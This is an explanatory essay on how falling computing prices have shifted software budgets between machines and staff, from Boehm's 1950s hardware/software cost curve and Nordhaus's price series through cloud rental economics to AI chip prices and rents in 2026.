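# How falling compute costs changed what a large investment in software buys

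## Machines, staff and rented computing in a software budget

The mix of machine time and human work that a software investment buys has changed greatly since the first commercial computers. In the 1950s and 1960s, an hour of computer time cost far more than an hour of a programmer's work. By 2005, computing had become so cheap that salaries dominated spending at most software businesses. At the companies building the leading AI models in 2026, machines are the largest expense again, even though a given amount of computing costs a tiny fraction of its 1960 price.

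The machine side of a software budget is usually called compute, which means computing work or the machine capacity to do it, whether a company owns the machines or rents them. Cloud computing means renting that capacity over a network and paying by use or under a contract. Suppliers fill large buildings with servers, which are computers that do work for other computers, and sell time on them. The best-known suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

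### What the money pays for

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2000), in *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment*, itemised the cost of programs that organisations write for their own use. It counted wages and benefits, materials, and indirect costs such as wear on equipment, utilities, travel, taxes, repairs and the overhead of departments like accounting. Everything other than pay came to slightly more than half of the total. That share is a poor guide to spending on compute because it combines machines with other costs such as rent and electricity. The Bureau also took the ratio of other costs to pay mainly from censuses of service industries, not from software projects, and applied it to programmers.

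Little of the money spent on staff goes on writing code. William Raduchel, an economist who had worked on more than a hundred corporate computing projects, estimated in a talk published as *The Economics of Software* (2006) that programming rarely made up more than 10 percent of the cost of building a system, and off-the-shelf software never more than 5 percent. Nearly all the rest went on configuring, testing and tuning, and he thought a good ratio was one designer to ten coders to a hundred testers. These are one practitioner's rough estimates, and a footnote to the talk reports that some experts put testing at only about half of development cost. Still, "engineers" in a software budget has to mean everyone who gets a system working and keeps it working. The Bureau of Economic Analysis used a survey of 487 organisations in which developing new software took 43 percent of the cost, and most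 of the remainder went on fixing, adapting and extending existing programs.

Offices, marketing, lawyers and the like make up the rest of the budget.

### Buying a server and renting one

A company that buys a server makes a capital expenditure, meaning that it spends money on an asset that will last for years. Many countries follow the rules of the International Accounting Standards Board, whose *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* covers tangible items that a company holds for use in its business and expects to use during more than one period. A server qualifies, so the company spreads the price over the server's useful life instead of charging it all to the first year. Accountants call each year's portion depreciation.

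*Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009), an early analysis of cloud computing from the University of California, Berkeley, used the example of a $2,100 server with a three-year life. The owner pays the full price on the first day and records a cost of $700 in each of the three years. An owner who no longer needs the machine after one year still has $1,400 to write off.

Amazon at that time charged 10 cents an hour for a basic rented machine. A customer who ran one without a break for three years, or 26,280 hours, would pay $2,628. A customer who needed it for 5,000 hours would pay $500. If the rented machine does the same work as the $2,100 server, buying and renting cost the same at 21,000 hours, so the buyer comes out ahead only by keeping the server busy about 80 percent of the time. (The assumption of equal work flatters renting, since ten cents bought a slice of a physical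 server. Leaving out the owner's power, cooling and building flatters buying, and by an estimate that Armbrust and colleagues cite, those roughly double the cost.)

Few owners kept their servers anywhere near that busy, because a company has to buy enough machines for its busiest hour. Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates of 5 to 20 percent utilisation for real data centres. In their worked example, a service needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. The owner pays for all 500 around the clock, or 12,000 server-hours a day, but uses only 7,200. Renting by the hour saves money in this example if the rental price is less than about 1.7 times the hourly cost of owning.

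Rent is an operating expense, meaning money spent on what the company uses up in the period, like salaries. Under international rules, the customer records the cost as an operating expense over the service period, even if it has committed to a fixed term, according to *Capitalising Your Cloud* (2022), a guide from the Cloud Industry Forum, a trade body. Finished software that a supplier runs on its own machines is treated the same way. IAS Plus' *IAS 38 — Cloud computing arrangements* reports that members of the committee that interprets the international standards generally agreed that a contract giving a customer only access to such software is a contract for a service.

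An operating expense can be as binding as a purchase. People who sell or recommend cloud computing often use "moving from capex to opex" to mean "paying only for what you use", but accountants do not. Richard Anning of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales complained in ITPro's *CapEx v OpEx* that the two professions use the same terms to mean different things. Armbrust and colleagues preferred to call the same benefit "pay as you go". Their phrase is better because the gain in their examples comes from not paying for idle hours, and would exist under any accounting treatment.

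"Capital" in the sense of money from investors is much broader than capital expenditure. A start-up that raises $2 million and spends all of it on salaries and rented servers has used up $2 million of capital and made no capital expenditure. National statistics also treat some software spending differently from company accounts. Raduchel noted that companies mostly had to charge the software they wrote for themselves to current expenses, whereas the Bureau of Economic Analysis has counted that spending as investment since a revision in October 1999. A bank programmer's salary could therefore be a running cost in the bank's books and an investment in the national accounts.

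Adding up AI spending across companies can count the same machines twice. When an AI company rents servers from Amazon, Amazon's capital expenditure and the AI company's operating expense cover the same machines. The largest cloud and internet companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of AI-related capital expenditure in 2026, some of it for leases, power contracts and upkeep, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Adding the rent their AI customers pay to that figure would be double counting.

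### Compute's share of the budget

Leave aside offices and marketing, and a software budget has two parts. Let *p* be the price of a unit of compute, *C* the number of units the company uses in a year, *w* the yearly cost of an engineer and *L* the number of engineers. The company spends *pC* on compute and *wL* on staff, so compute's cost share, the fraction of the budget that goes to compute, is

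pC / (pC + wL)

For a company that owns its machines, *pC* should be the yearly cost of using them, not the cash spent on them that year. For example, a company might spend $1.5 million a year on staff and buy $3 million of servers every third year. Counted in cash, compute is 67 percent of its budget in the year of purchase and zero in the next two. If the purchase is spread evenly over three years, compute is 40 percent of the budget every year.

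Suppose two companies, one that makes payroll software and one that forecasts the weather, each use a million units of compute at $1 a unit and employ ten engineers at $150,000 each. That salary is about right for the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives median developer pay in May 2025 as $135,980 overall and $164,550 at software publishers, though benefits and payroll taxes would add to the employer's cost. Both companies start with a budget of $2.5 million, 40 percent of it for compute, and then the price of compute halves.

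The payroll company uses the cheaper machines for work such as more frequent backups and more thorough tests, but its customers need a limited number of payslips, so its use of computing grows by half. The weather company can always improve a forecast by dividing the atmosphere into smaller cells, which takes much more computing, and its use grows fourfold.

| | Price per unit | Units used | Compute bill | Staff bill | Compute's share |
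|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies, before | $1.00 | 1 million | $1.00 million | $1.5 million | 40% |
| Payroll company, after | $0.50 | 1.5 million | $0.75 million | $1.5 million | 33% |
| Weather company, after | $0.50 | 4 million | $2.00 million | $1.5 million | 57% |

The same fall in price has moved compute's share of the two budgets in opposite directions. With the staff bill fixed, halving the price of compute lowers its share if use less than doubles and raises it if use more than doubles. More generally, if the price falls to 1/*k* of its old level, the share falls unless use grows at least *k*-fold.

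Spending on staff can also change. If the payroll company spends its leftover $250,000 on engineers, compute's share drops further, to 30 percent. The weather company's new budget comes to $3.5 million. It can raise another million dollars, or it can hold its spending at $2.5 million and keep only three engineers and a part-timer, in which case compute takes 80 percent. If the better forecasts bring in enough customers to pay for twenty engineers, compute's share returns to 40 percent, with compute use still at four times its old level.

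When the price of compute falls, how a company divides its software budget also depends on how much more compute it finds worth using and what happens to its payroll in the meantime. The division depends partly on how easily compute can replace staff, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

The AI industry is in a position similar to the weather company's. Axios reports that computing costs are falling fast but use is growing faster, so total spending is rising. It calls this a Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines went together with greater use of coal. Higher spending on compute doesn't necessarily mean that compute takes up a larger share of a company's budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the AI company Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and the infrastructure around it between July and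 September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Working out how the balance of Anthropic's budget changed would also require its payroll figures.

### Cheaper computing, staff-heavy budgets and cheaper start-ups

Three claims about the economics of software are separate, though writers often treat them as one: that computing became cheaper, that software budgets moved towards staff, and that starting a software company became cheaper. All three may be true of a given decade, but evidence for one can give almost no support to another.

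The claim that computing became cheaper is only about *p*, the price of a unit of computation. It means that price-performance, the amount of computation one dollar buys, has risen. Price records are enough to establish this, without any information about how companies spent their money.

Budgets moved towards staff if *pC* fell relative to *wL*. That can fail to happen even when computing gets cheaper, as the weather company shows, and it can happen even when the price of computing stays the same. If both companies had kept paying $1 a unit for a million units while engineers' pay doubled to $300,000, compute's share would have fallen from 40 to 25 percent. Rising pay did matter in practice. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that the price of software that businesses wrote for themselves rose by an average of 4.1 percent a year from 1959 to 1998, while machines became far cheaper.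 That series is somewhat suspect, though, because the Bureau assumed that programmers never became more productive. Every rise in their pay therefore passed straight into the index, which shows that programmers became more expensive but not whether a working program did.

The claim that starting a company became cheaper refers to the cost of experimentation, the money needed to learn whether a new product or company is worth funding further. This is a sum of money rather than a price or a share. A founder who wants to try out an idea for a month can rent the $2,100 server for about $73. Renting costs more per hour than owning (10 cents against 8, if the owner keeps the machine in constant use and electricity is ignored), but the founder needs far less money to find out whether anyone wants the product. The cost of starting can therefore fall even when the price of compute rises. Free software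 or cheaper advertising could also lower it without any change in computing.

Armbrust and colleagues wrote that developers of new internet services no longer needed large outlays on hardware. They based this on prices and worked examples, and did not measure what companies spent before launch. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell cloud computing, helped fund their laboratory. The claim could still be right, but confirming it takes data on actual start-ups.

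### From dear machines to dear staff and back

The history falls roughly into three periods. In the first, the 1950s and 1960s, machines were expensive. Raduchel recalled that software was then a minor part of the cost of a computer system and that suppliers gave it away. The evidence for those years consists of price records and surveys of how organisations divided their computing budgets.

Staff became the more expensive input around the 1970s, though the change has no sharp date. Budget surveys cover this period too. For its later part, founders and investors have also reported what it cost to start a company, and studies have compared start-ups before and after cloud computing arrived in 2006.

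Compute has recently come to dominate spending again, this time at AI companies. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and the other two companies' from stock-market filings. Company accounts of this kind are the main evidence on AI developers. Finding out whether something similar is happening at the far more numerous firms that only use AI requires those firms' spending records, which show what they pay their engineers and what they pay for tokens, the small units of text by which AI suppliers bill. Neither kind of record can directly show how much AI research a company could still do with plenty of compute and few researchers, or the reverse, so economists use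 models to study that question.

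## What price records show about the cost of computing

After inflation, the price of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about 250 million between the 1960s and the early 2000s. Official statistics show a much smaller fall over the same period. Much of the disagreement is about how to compare the prices of machines that change from year to year. The price of computation has kept falling since the early 2000s, although the rent on AI chips rose in 2026.

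### Pricing a product that keeps changing

How much cheaper computers have become depends on which machines are compared. Suppose a shop sells a basic model that does 100 calculations a second for $1,000, a model twice as fast for $1,400, and a model with the basic speed and twice the memory for $1,200. A year later, the basic model costs $800, and a new machine with three times the basic speed and twice the memory costs $1,200. The price of the basic model has fallen by 20%, while $1,200 now buys a machine three times as fast as it did a year earlier, with the same memory.

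A matched-model comparison uses only the machines on sale in both years. The basic model's price fell from $1,000 to $800, so the index falls by 20 percent. The new machine has no earlier price, so it doesn't count until the following year.

Another method is to divide the price by the speed. The basic model cost $10 for each calculation per second in the first year, and the new machine costs $4 by the same measure, so the cost of a standard computation has fallen by 60 percent. This method leaves out the extra memory and anything else a buyer might care about.

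Hedonic regression estimates how much each feature of a machine adds to its price. In the first year, another 100 calculations a second added $400 and doubling the memory added $200. The new machine does 200 more calculations a second than the $1,000 machine and has twice the memory, so at those rates it would have cost $1,000 + $800 + $200 = $2,000. It sells for $1,200, so the price adjusted for features fell 40 percent. Statisticians fit such equations to many machines at once, and the accuracy of the result depends on which features they include.

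Each of these methods produces a quality-adjusted price index, a series corrected for improvements in newer machines, but their results range from 20 to 60 percent. If customers had stopped buying the basic model until its price fell to $600, the matched-model figure would also have been 40 percent. The matched-model method is badly wrong when a manufacturer keeps old models at their old prices and sells better ones alongside them. Buyers then get more for their money each year, but the index stays flat.

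### From clerks to personal computers

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007) priced standard computations back to pencil and paper. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices. His unit is roughly the computing power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so he used different tests for different periods and linked the results. For the earliest devices he used the time needed for an addition. For computers from about the Second World War to 1975 he used a formula that combines memory, word length, calculation time and the time taken to get data in and out. After that he relied mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run on each machine. To calculate costs, he counted 10 percent interest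 and 10 percent depreciation a year on each machine, added running costs, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year.

Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after adjusting for inflation, and by about 73 trillion relative to wages. Almost all of the decline came after 1945. The table gives Nordhaus's logarithmic rates as ordinary percentages, because logarithmic rates look larger when prices fall fast.

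| Period | Fall in price per year, after inflation | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus also found a slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s when he compared decades differently, but he could not determine its timing or cause.

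An index chained from this many links could be far from the truth, so Nordhaus checked it by having a colleague run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a 1.7 GHz Dell. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion, though the test covers only arithmetic. The choice of benchmark matters more than the chaining. For 1992 to 2002, tests based on everyday PC programs imply that prices fell by about 40 percent a year, compared with 46 percent for the machines in Nordhaus's own data. The figures from before 1945 are much less reliable, and estimates for the same early machine differ by as much as a factor of three.

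### Why the official indices fell more slowly

The Bureau of Economic Analysis's price index for computers and peripherals fell by about 17 percent a year after inflation from 1969 to 2004, according to Nordhaus's table of indices, though his text implies 21 percent. His own series for the price of computation fell by 40 percent a year over nearly the same period. Over 35 years, computers would become about 700 times cheaper at the official rate, and computation about 50 million times cheaper at Nordhaus's.

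Narrower studies found rates in between. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for personal computers and workstations dropped by about 27 percent a year from 1993 to 2004. Nordhaus cites two academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s that found declines of 31 and 32 percent a year.

One reason Nordhaus gives for the gap is that government statisticians adjusted for a computer's features but did not test how fast it ran programs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' regression for desktop machines included clock speed, memory, disk size, brand and extras such as speakers, but no benchmark. The Bureau dropped the regression after 2003 and began valuing features using information from the internet, still without a benchmark.

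The other reason, which he thought more important, is that a computer contains much more than a processor. In late 2005 a Dell desktop sold for $809, and its processor sold for $218. The remaining $591 paid for drives, ports, software, assembly and the box, and those things got cheaper more slowly than processors did.

The two series suit different buyers. The official index is probably closer to the price change an office sees when it replaces its PCs, because the office pays for whole computers. But it greatly understates the fall in price for weather forecasters and AI developers, who are buying calculation.

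There is a separate dispute over whether official figures keep up with newer kinds of computing. In *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel noted that the US national accounts showed weak investment in computing equipment in the 2010s, even though cloud companies were spending enormous sums on it. They suggested that these companies were making much of their own equipment and that GDP might be missing some of it. The paper also reports that two of the three had already made major improvements to price indices for computing and communications equipment, but still found little sign in economy-wide data that cloud computing had raised productivity.

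### The price of renting from Amazon

Quality adjustment matters for rented computers too. In the early years of its EC2 rental service, Amazon introduced a machine with 20 times the computing power of its basic one at 8 times the price, according to the University of Washington page *Lowest Possible Price for a 3-year Rental of 1 EC2 Compute Unit*. Amazon had not cut any existing prices, so a matched-model index would not have changed. But a customer who could use the bigger machine now paid 60 percent less per unit of computing.

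Byrne and colleagues built quality-adjusted price indices for three Amazon products. All three fell quickly, and from the beginning of 2014 each fell at a double-digit annual rate. Fortune (2016) reported a similar estimate from Deutsche Bank's analysts, who found that prices for Amazon's basic services had fallen 10 to 20 percent a year since 2014. The analysts also thought that Amazon's frequent price cuts had peaked in early 2014 and then slowed, while Byrne and colleagues found that the decline sped up. Both can be true because a better machine at the same price lowers a quality-adjusted index without an announced price cut.

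These falls are slower than those in Nordhaus's series for the preceding decades. This may be partly because a cloud customer also pays for buildings, electricity, technicians and the supplier's profit, which don't get cheaper nearly as fast as processors.

### AI chips

Most AI work runs on GPUs, chips originally made for drawing images, which do thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks their peak speed per dollar of purchase price, leaving out electricity and cooling. Steven Ponce, who redrew that chart, puts the best value at about 500 million calculations per second per dollar in 2008 and over 50 billion in 2022. That is a hundredfold gain in 14 years, so the price of a given speed fell 28 percent a year on average.

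Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023 by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year on average through the end of 2025, with a likely range of 36 to 66 percent, so the same computation became a third cheaper each year. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier.

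New chips cost more than old ones, but their speed has grown faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. These figures use speeds from specification sheets, and real programs often run well below those speeds. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside customer.

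### Rents and memory prices rose in 2026

Renting AI chips became more expensive in 2026. The price of a one-year contract for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Short-term rents for the same chip rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported by the Korean journalist 정 in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Both are matched-model comparisons, which track the same chip over time, so customers were paying more for the same computation, not for better hardware.

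Suppliers' own announcements agree. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its prices for some Nvidia models by 17 to 21 percent from October, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. On Nvidia's November earnings call, its finance chief, Colette Kress, described customers renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, as Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports. (Nvidia has an obvious interest in old chips keeping their value.)

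The increase did not reach every chip. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked the median advertised rent for fixed groups of models from October 2024 to November 2026. The newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and older ones fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The jump in the newest group probably overstates the rise in price, because the group includes the powerful B300, which does not appear in Epoch AI's sales data before 2025. An expensive new model can raise the median even if no existing chip costs more. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* uses a separate index for each of three chips, with a weighting meant to keep changes in the mix of quotes from moving the index.

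By about the end of November, the market seemed to be weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes several weeks of excess supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare capacity. A few weeks is too short a period to show whether the year's price increase will reverse.

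Memory also became more expensive. Nebius raised its memory prices by about 41 percent, twice the increase in its chip rents. Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for rented computing, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for server memory would rise by 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and keep rising through late 2027. This matters for AI because memory makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

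AI got cheaper even though hardware became more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year.

### An hour of machine time and an hour of work

Programmers' pay changed far less than the cost of computing. From 1959 to 1998, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's index for in-house software, which is driven by wages, rose 4.1 percent a year. General US inflation was between 4 and 4.5 percent a year, depending on the index, so by this measure an hour of programming cost about the same in real terms in 1998 as in 1959.

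Nordhaus's figures imply that pay rose slowly across the economy. He gives the cost of computation in dollars and in hours of work, and dividing the dollars by the hours gives the wage he used: $12.50 an hour in the 1960s, $14.50 in the 1980s and $16.60 in the early 2000s, all in 2006 dollars. (Judging by the growth rates he gives alongside, the printed hours for the 1980s are ten times too high, and the $14.50 corrects for that.) These wages are for workers in general. Programmers earn more, and the next table assumes they earned twice as much in every decade. The table's hourly cost for machines is Nordhaus's median cost of a computation multiplied by the number of computations his median machine did in an hour.

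| | One hour of the median machine (2006 dollars) | One hour of a programmer (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | $355 | $25 |
| 1970s | $159 | $30 |
| 1980s | $26 | $29 |
| 1990s | $3 | $29 |
| 2000–06 | $0.41 | $33 |

In the 1960s, an hour of machine time cost about as much as 14 hours of a programmer's work. By the early 2000s, an hour of a programmer's work cost as much as 80 hours on a machine nearly 300,000 times faster. The machine figures are rough, partly because the median machine changed so much between decades, and the assumption that programmers earned twice the average wage is a guess. But even if they earned four times the average wage, an hour on the 1960s machine would still have cost seven times as much as an hour of their work.

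Around the 1980s, the hourly cost of a computer fell below that of a programmer. Total spending on staff could have overtaken spending on computers sooner, because many programmers shared one machine. Ten programmers sharing the median 1970s machine would together have cost $300 an hour, compared with $159 for the machine.

### What 10 million dollars bought

Suppose an investor had $10 million, at 2006 prices, to spend on software at four different dates, and could spend it all on computing or all on engineers.

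For the first three dates, the cost of computation is Nordhaus's median for the 1960s, the 1980s and 2000–06. An engineer's pay for those dates is twice Nordhaus's average wage for 2,000 hours a year. For 2026, it is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 median of $135,980, or $85,000 in 2006 dollars, because consumer prices rose by about 60 percent between 2006 and 2025. The pay figures exclude benefits and payroll taxes, and including them would reduce the number of engineers.

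The cost of computation in 2026 is much harder to compare with earlier costs, because Nordhaus's series stops in 2006. One way to extend the series is to use later estimates for chips. The best GPUs provided about 100 times as much computation per dollar in 2022 as in 2008, and Epoch AI's figures for all AI chips rise another 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Multiplying these increases gives about 250 times as much computation per dollar as in 2000–06.

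The other estimate starts from rental prices. Ten million dollars in 2006 is about $16 million now, enough to rent about 560 H100s around the clock for a year at September's price of $3.28 an hour each. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 can do about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 32-bit numbers, the size that Our World in Data uses. Nordhaus placed supercomputers on his scale by counting each arithmetic operation of this general kind as 475 of his computations. Multiplying these figures gives 4 × 10²⁷ computations for the year.

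| Around | Computations for $10 million | Compared with 1965 | Cost of an engineer for a year | Engineer-years for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1 | $50,000 | 200 |
| 1985 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 700 times | $58,000 | 170 |
| 2005 | 7 × 10²² | 250 million times | $66,000 | 150 |
| 2026 | 2 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁷ | 60 billion to 14 trillion times | $85,000 | 120 |

The two estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of more than 200. The lower one leaves out the large gain buyers got on suitable work by switching from an ordinary processor to a GPU. The higher one assumes that the chip always runs at its peak speed. A program that has to run one step at a time, like much ordinary business software, would run far below that speed.

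The engineer column depends on the assumed wage premium. If engineers in 1965 earned three times the average wage, the money would have bought 133 engineer-years instead of 200. Neither this nor the uncertainty about 2026 is nearly large enough to close the gap between the columns. In 1965 the investor could have had about 14 typical computers or 200 engineers for a working year. Forty years later the same money bought 12,000 far better computers or 150 engineers.

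### How much computing people bought, and what they got from it

Nobody in the example spends the whole sum on one thing, and prices alone can't show how people divided their money. *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a study by Byrne and colleagues, reports that Amazon's web services revenue grew 70 percent in 2015, while prices were falling by at least 10 percent a year. Customers must therefore have bought nearly twice as much as the year before, a conclusion that depends on the revenue figure as well as the prices.

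Nordhaus also needed more than prices to estimate use, so he drew on counts of machines and their power. He estimated that the computing available for each hour worked in the United States grew about a trillionfold between the middle of the twentieth century and 2005. Over roughly the same period, as the price of a computation fell almost to zero, computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1 percent of the country's capital stock to 2.3 percent.

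Price records are also a poor guide to whether software improved. Nordhaus left out both the cost of software and how much more useful it made a machine. The 150 engineers of 2005 had programming languages and tools that the 200 engineers of 1965 lacked, and may well have produced far more, but a wage series would not show it. A trillion times as much computation also does not mean a trillion times as much benefit. Nordhaus thought that the value of one more computation had probably fallen about as fast as its price, because people saved computing for the calculations they needed most when it was expensive.

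## What budget surveys show about hardware and software spending since 1955

Barry Boehm, later known for his research on software costs, started as a programmer at the US aircraft and weapons maker General Dynamics in 1955. In *A View of 20th and 21st Century Software Engineering* (2006), he recalled that on his first day his supervisor showed him the company's computer and told him that the company was paying $600 an hour for it and $2 an hour for him, and that he should act accordingly. At those rates, a programmer's 40-hour week cost as much as eight minutes of computing. Boehm learned to work through his programs by hand before running them.

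Boehm's ratio of 300 to 1 is far above the 14 to 1 that Nordhaus's figures suggest for the 1960s, partly because neither the computer, which filled a large room, nor the programmer, a new recruit, was typical. It also compares only hourly prices, not total spending. If General Dynamics had given each recruit two minutes of machine time a week, it would have spent four times as much on their pay as on their computing. Boehm also made the most famous claim about how organisations divided their spending between hardware and software.

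### Boehm's curve

In May 1973, Boehm published a chart of how spending on computer systems divides between hardware and software. Software starts at about 15 percent in 1955 and reaches about 90 percent in 1985, so the last twelve years of the curve were a forecast. Derek Jones, who studies data on software development, traced the chart's origins in Shape of Code's *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023). He found that a simple formula reproduces it almost perfectly:

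software's percentage = 6.2 + 85.3 / (1 + e^((1965 − year)/4.8))

The formula gives 16 percent for 1955, 49 percent for 1965, 78 percent for 1973 and 90 percent for 1985. Real budgets seldom fit a formula this closely, so whoever drew the curve probably joined a few estimates with a smooth line.

Even taken at face value, Boehm's curve shows a fall in hardware's share of spending, not in the amount of computing organisations used. On the curve, hardware spending falls from about five times software spending to about a ninth of it, a roughly fiftyfold change in the ratio. Over the same 30 years, by Nordhaus's figures, the price of a computation fell about 20,000-fold. Programmers' pay roughly kept up with inflation, so organisations on the curve must have bought something like 400 times as much computation for each hour of programming. If they had bought the same amount per hour as before,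 hardware would have shrunk to a tiny fraction of one percent of the total.

### Where the figures came from

The same chart appears in a volume of CCIP-85, a US Air Force study of the computing its commanders would need in the 1980s. Boehm co-authored another volume. According to Shape of Code, neither the article nor the volume with the chart gives specific hardware and software costs. Boehm's 1972 RAND report, *Software and Its Impact*, gives three examples. The last column of this table is calculated from his figures.

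| | Hardware | Software | Software's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, early 1970s | one part | three parts | 75% |
| A military command system | $50–100 million | $722 million | 88–94% |
| Recent NASA spending | $100 million | $200 million | 67% |

The $722 million figure also appears in the final volume of CCIP-85, the United States Air Force's *Information Processing/Data Automation Implications of Air Force Command and Control Requirements* (1972). There it is an estimate of future software costs for the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, a network of computers for military headquarters. The Pentagon had chosen the hardware supplier only in October 1971. The machines were to cost $50 million, and the study put the cost of the four-year buying process at about another $50 million, which may explain the top of Boehm's range. His most extreme example therefore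 compares a purchase price with a forecast of programming costs.

The forecast had some basis, though. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, planned to have 200 programmers work full-time for three years on moving to the new computers. CCIP-85 valued a year of each programmer's work at $30,000 to $40,000, so the move would cost $18 million to $24 million for that command alone. Software for these systems was also expensive because programmers had to write much of it twice. The study reports that they had to rewrite 95 percent of the completed software for one earlier Air Force command system and 67 percent for another.

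*DOD Weapon Systems Software Acquisition and Management Study* (Asch, Kelliher and colleagues, 1975) quotes CCIP-85's estimate that the Air Force had $5 billion invested in computer hardware and spent $1 billion a year on software. These figures are not directly comparable, because the hardware was bought over many years. If it lasted ten years, it would cost $500 million a year, and software would make up two-thirds of the combined annual cost.

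These estimates also had a weak basis. David Fisher of the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose 1974 paper Asch and colleagues summarise, wrote that CCIP-85's cost figures were based entirely on analogy with industry and were poorly documented. So CCIP-85 used ratios from industry to estimate military costs, and other writers then used the military curve to describe computing in general.

The 1955 end of the curve may come from a 1968 article by Werner Frank on software for systems used through terminals. Jones suggests this because Frank had published his own chart of hardware and software shares, with a forecast. If so, the starting point is another author's estimate, with no known survey behind it.

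### Cragon, Frank and Boehm's reply

Harvey Cragon disputed Boehm's curve in *The Myth of the Hardware/Software Cost Ratio* (1982). According to Shape of Code, he cited several large groups of computer users whose recent ratios were about the same as Boehm's from the early 1970s. On Boehm's curve, software's share would have risen from about 75 percent to nearly 90 percent in that time. Cragon thought Boehm's data described projects in which an organisation pays once to develop new software for a single installation, or for a first installation with more hardware to follow.

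A year later, in *The History of Myth No. 1*, Frank reproduced 15 charts from articles that had presented Boehm's forecast as fact, and said that he and Boehm shared responsibility for the myth. In a reply to Cragon, Boehm corrected what he saw as misreadings and ended by saying that they agreed on the main points.

They could well agree, because Boehm had used the ratio mainly to argue for making software cheaper. For example, he proposed buying a computer with at least 50 percent more capacity than the job needed, since programming costs rise steeply once a program nearly fills the machine. Spending more on hardware to save programmers' time makes sense for a one-off system with expensive software, whatever happens to the average budget.

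Around 1980, when it was clear that software's share would not reach 90 percent by 1985, new projections appeared for 1990. Jones fitted a trend to figures from a 1984 report and found that software would take 84 percent of the Defense Department's computing budget by 1990. In 2023 he was still asking readers whether this had happened. Raduchel wrote in 2006 that the US military expected software to make up most of the cost of future weapons systems, which is a much stronger claim because the total includes the weapon as well as its computers. Vienneau (2013) stated that hardware's share of system costs had been declining for decades, and listed Boehm's article among his references.

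Jones had read the chart more narrowly in Shape of Code's *Cost ratio for bespoke hardware+software* (2019), as covering custom command systems delivered to the Air Force, not commercial products or even custom commercial systems. That seems right for the 1970s part of the curve, though the NASA example shows that Boehm's evidence was a little wider.

### One program on one machine, and on a hundred

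To illustrate Cragon's point, suppose a program costs $9 million to write and runs on computers that cost $1 million each. If copying the program is free, software's share of total spending falls as more computers run it.

| Computers | Hardware | Software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $9 million | 90% |
| 9 | $9 million | $9 million | 50% |
| 100 | $100 million | $9 million | 8% |

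In all three rows, the programmers do the same work for the same pay, and each computer costs the same. Software would reach 90 percent of spending in the last row only if the price of a computer fell to $10,000. If each installation also needs $100,000 of adaptation and training, software's share with 100 computers is 16 percent.

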